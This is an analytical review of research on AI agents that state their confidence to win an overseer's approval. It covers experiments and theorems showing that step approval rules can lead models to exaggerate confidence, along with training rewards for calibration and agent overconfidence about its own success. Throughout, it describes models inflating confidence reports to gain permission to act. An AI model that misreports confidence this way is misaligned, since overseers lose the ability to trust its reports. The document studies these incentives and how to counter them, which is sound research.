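The setup made several of these results almost inevitable. Without a bonus, the program picks the answer with the smallest squared error among the 32. With a bonus, it picks from the same 32 answers by a different standard, so the error can only stay the same or rise. Likewise, the best of the 32 answers can't have a larger error than the first.

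The setup also makes exaggeration grow with the bonus. For a given set of answers, a larger bonus can only move the choice from an answer below the threshold to one above it. Once the bonus reaches 1, it exceeds any possible loss of accuracy, so every answer above the threshold beats every answer below it, and raising the bonus further changes nothing. The rank correlation of 0.89 is what five bonus levels give if exaggeration rises twice and then stays flat.

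The sizes are still informative because they depend on how much a real model's confidence varies between answers. The reported percentages imply an average squared error of about 0.55 for a single answer, 0.27 for the best of 32 without a bonus, and 0.39 with the largest bonus, 4. Even that bonus cancelled less than half of the improvement from selection.

The bunching just above the threshold occurs in large part because the program's choices depend on whether each answer is right. Among wrong answers that clear the threshold, it favors the least confident one, which is closest to the threshold. Lovén and colleagues also tried a selector that favors higher confidence among the answers that clear the threshold, which is an assumption of one of their theorems. The bunching reversed at two of the three thresholds. It remained at 0.9, but only because every confidence above 0.9 counts as close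 to the threshold. A selector that used the estimated chance of success instead of the actual outcome would have matched the theory more closely, but they did not run one.

Choosing among finished answers also differs from exaggerating. Qwen wrote its answers before the program applied any threshold, its weights never changed, and its "report" was a by-product of writing. A more confident answer may also be a different answer, with a different chance of being right, whereas the theory assumes the action stays the same. Lovén and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of the mechanism and leave open whether training would produce the same pattern.

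Lovén and colleagues tried only step rules for approval. They measured how many answers cleared the threshold, but not what an overseer would have gained by approving them. The training studies below also don't compare steps with smooth rules.

### What a step gives a learner to follow

A model in training has to try an exaggeration that raises its reward before it can learn to use it. In the running example, the threshold is 0.7 and approval is worth 0.09. If a model's true chance of success is 0.5, a report of 0.6 scores 0.01 less than an honest report that is refused, and a report of 0.7 scores 0.05 more. A model that changes its report in small steps gets worse results at first, so it stays at 0.5.

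Language models usually learn by policy-gradient methods, in which the model produces varied outputs and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Some reports may then land above the threshold by chance. When they do, the theorem of Lovén and colleagues mentioned earlier implies that training pushes the average report above the truth. Reports equally far above and below the truth get the same Brier penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't shift the average. But the higher reports win approval more often, so training favors them.

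The proof assumes the following:

- The score is the Brier score, and the chance of approval never falls as the report rises.
- Training shifts the average report without changing the spread around it.
- The spread is symmetric, its density has a single peak and thin tails (the technical condition is log-concavity), and every report has some chance of occurring.

The last assumption, an unlimited symmetric spread, does not fit real confidences, which lie between 0 and 1. Lovén and colleagues show that this matters. In one of their examples, reports follow a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.7. Training then leaves truthful reporting unchanged if approval has about 7.6 times the weight of accuracy. At somewhat smaller approval weights, training pushes the report down, even though a rational agent would exaggerate.

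The theorem also gives only the direction in which training pushes the average report, and the push may be tiny. Suppose the reports in the running example follow a full bell curve around their average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2% of the reports from a model that is truthful on average reach 0.7. By calculation, training then raises the average from 0.5 to about 0.67. With a standard deviation of 0.05, only about 3 reports in 100,000 reach the threshold, and the average settles at 0.5001. An average of about 0.74 would earn more, but training that follows the slope will not reach it.

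A smooth rule can be much easier to learn. Under the ramp, which in theory sorts agents as well as the step, the same model's reward rises steadily from 0.01 at a report of 0.5 to 0.05 at a report of 0.7, so small changes to its report can lead it to the highest reward. The difference matters to the overseer because the step at 0.7 works only if agents exaggerate. If every type between 0.4 and 0.7 stayed truthful, the overseer would refuse them all, and its gain would fall from 0.18 to 0.135 per agent.

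The variation in reports that leads the type-0.5 model to exaggerate also makes the overseer's sorting less exact. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of approval rises smoothly with the average report instead of jumping at the threshold, and its slope is at most about 4. This is below the critical slope that Lovén and Tarkoma derive, which is 6.67 in this example, so the overseer can no longer sort agents perfectly.

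Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Lovén and colleagues note that a strong enough penalty keeps exaggeration within bounds if the starting model is calibrated and stays fixed as the reference. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after each round, the penalty only slows the drift.

### Training with a smooth score

Damani and colleagues tested the accuracy half of the theory by training a model rather than selecting among its answers. They used 20,000 questions that each require two pieces of evidence. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs to give the model good reason to be unsure. The model was again a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and its reward was the one described earlier, 1 for a correct answer plus the Brier score of its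 stated confidence.

The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03, mostly because of the Brier reward, which rewards accurate confidence. Prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty without this reward reduced the gap only to 0.34. With the reward but without the analysis, the gap was 0.09.

Confidences can have a small gap and still do a poor job of separating good answers from bad ones. The trained model gave a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its average squared error was 0.21. The model was right on 62% of the questions, so stating 62% every time would have given an error of about 0.235, only slightly worse. The confidences would therefore help an overseer tell individual actions apart much less than the 0.03 gap suggests.

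The model also stayed overconfident on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21 for this model and 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. When this model gave several contradictory answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

A separate model, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were right, did almost as well, with a gap of 0.07 on the original questions and 0.24 on the others. A predictor like this could serve as the outside party that Lovén and Tarkoma suggest, since it has no stake in approval.

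Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared the Brier reward with one of their own on newer models. Their model states two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. Their reward adds a penalty to the Brier reward for any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. They trained on mathematics and tested on mathematics and other subjects. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

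| Model and training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with Brier score | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, with Brier score | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Improving calibration sometimes reduced accuracy. For a third model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, adding the Brier score lowered accuracy in mathematics from 59% to 52%. With RL-ARC, accuracy was 57%.

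Part of RL-ARC's advantage may come from a bias in its reward, because the two penalties encourage the model to understate its confidence. If each had a weight of 1, a model with an even chance of being right would do best to state 0.4 for its answer and 0.2 for its reasoning. Since these models are mostly overconfident, lowering their stated confidence makes it more accurate on average, but the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule.

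### Training with stated thresholds

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models guess because tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. The paper proposes that tests include a stated confidence target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds the target.

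This is a proposal for marking tests, and the argument for it is theoretical. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment. According to the accompanying notes, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, four leading models were given 4,326 factual questions with different instructions about when to abstain. Only the instructions varied, not the models' training, so the experiment shows how models respond to a stated rule, not what they would learn from being rewarded under it.

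Other researchers have used such penalties as training rewards. A fixed penalty trains the model to use a single cut-off. For example, if a correct answer scores 1 point and a mistake always loses 9, the model learns to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, so it refuses too often for a user who would accept 60%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses this by training a model to follow whatever confidence target it is given. It reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

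*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence, because training with randomly drawn targets proved unstable. The model's reward is the average of what it would have earned across all targets. For one choice of weights, this average equals the reward for correctness plus the Brier score that Damani and colleagues use.

This is the construction described earlier, in which weighted threshold penalties add up to a smooth score. Tan and colleagues prove the related result that, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, the rewards that never favor a deliberate error are exactly the weighted sums of such penalties. Training on thresholds is therefore closely related to training with a smooth score, and comparing the two is not the same as comparing a stepped approval rule with a smooth one.

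None of these rewards gives the model anything extra for being allowed to act. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a stated confidence of 0.9 brings no benefit beyond its score, and a correct answer earns the same point whatever the confidence. When a model can abstain, its reward does depend on whether it answers, but answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the chance of being correct equals the target. By contrast, an agent in Lovén and Tarkoma's model gets a further 0.09 for approval, whether or not the action then succeeds. Without that extra reward, a model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly, so these studies show how well training can teach accurate confidence but not how much of that accuracy would remain if confidence also brought permission to act.

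### How well agents predict their own success

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, works much like rewarding an agent for accuracy without offering approval. Its standard objective is the logarithmic score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that if a model could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, training would not yet have finished, so a pretrained model should be roughly calibrated. It reprints OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

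The chance of success is much easier to judge when choosing between four given answers than when attempting a long task. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested in 2026 gave their patches an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked. This overconfidence is large compared with the exaggeration that approval causes in theory. An overseer with a break-even probability of 0.4 would approve a group of such patches based on the average estimate and lose as a result, even if every agent reported its confidence honestly.

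When evaluators test how well an agent predicts its own success on a long task, they usually stop the agent if it runs out of steps, and often count the task as failed. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* shows that the score then rewards forecasting the chance of success within the step budget rather than the chance of eventual success. Suppose an agent would eventually succeed 60% of the time, but the evaluator cuts off half of the runs that would have succeeded. The agent then scores best by reporting 0.3, and an honest 0.6 looks overconfident. Leaving out the unfinished runs can also mislead. On a simulated shopping site, including them changed which forecasts were judged better.

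### People paid to tell the truth

The theory assumes that agents respond exactly to the score they lose by reporting falsely, but people do not. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the payment rule described earlier in which a quadratic score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, so attitudes to risk should not matter.

When participants received full figures on how their reports affected their chances of winning, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. Participants reported more truthfully when the experimenters withheld the figures. In a separate test, people simply chose among the lotteries that different reports would bring, and most did not pick the one that is best according to the theory.

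A calculation shows why a report near the middle of the scale is tempting. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error of the reported probability.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Moving the report from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 15 percentage points to the chance of winning the prize in the unlikely case and takes away only 5 in the likely one. Someone who underestimates how much more likely the second case is will think this a good trade. The mistake lowers their overall chance by just one point. The penalty for a small lie is similarly low under a smooth approval rule, which makes a small exaggeration worthwhile there too. In this experiment, people misreported even though the report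 affected nothing but the prize.

An overseer of human experts could therefore set the threshold in the wrong place by relying on the Brier formula. An expert whose belief is below one half would tend to report too high even without wanting approval, and an expert whose belief is above one half would tend to report too low. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's results do not apply directly to language models, which learn from the rewards they receive and need not understand a description of the rule.

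Dee, Dobbie, Jacob and Rockoff (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied New York State's Regents exams, which students need to pass to graduate from high school. For years, teachers at the students' own schools marked the exams. Too few scores fell just below the pass marks, and too many fell at or just above them. The researchers estimate that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks.

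This resembles the predicted bunching, and here too the report decides permission and the reporter cares about the outcome. But the teachers received no score for accuracy. The number of extra points they could justify presumably limited them, and the overseer had no formula for that limit to use in setting the pass mark. The benefit also went to the student rather than to the teacher who made the report.

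Inflating a student's score past the pass mark raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 percentage points. The inflation therefore helped some students in one way and hurt them in another. A model that gives approval a fixed value leaves this out.

The manipulation stopped after New York ended the re-marking of exams just below the cut-offs and moved marking out of the students' own schools. New York kept the pass marks as sharp as before and removed the bunching by changing who reported the scores. An overseer might similarly ask a predictor with no stake in approval to report the confidence in an agent.
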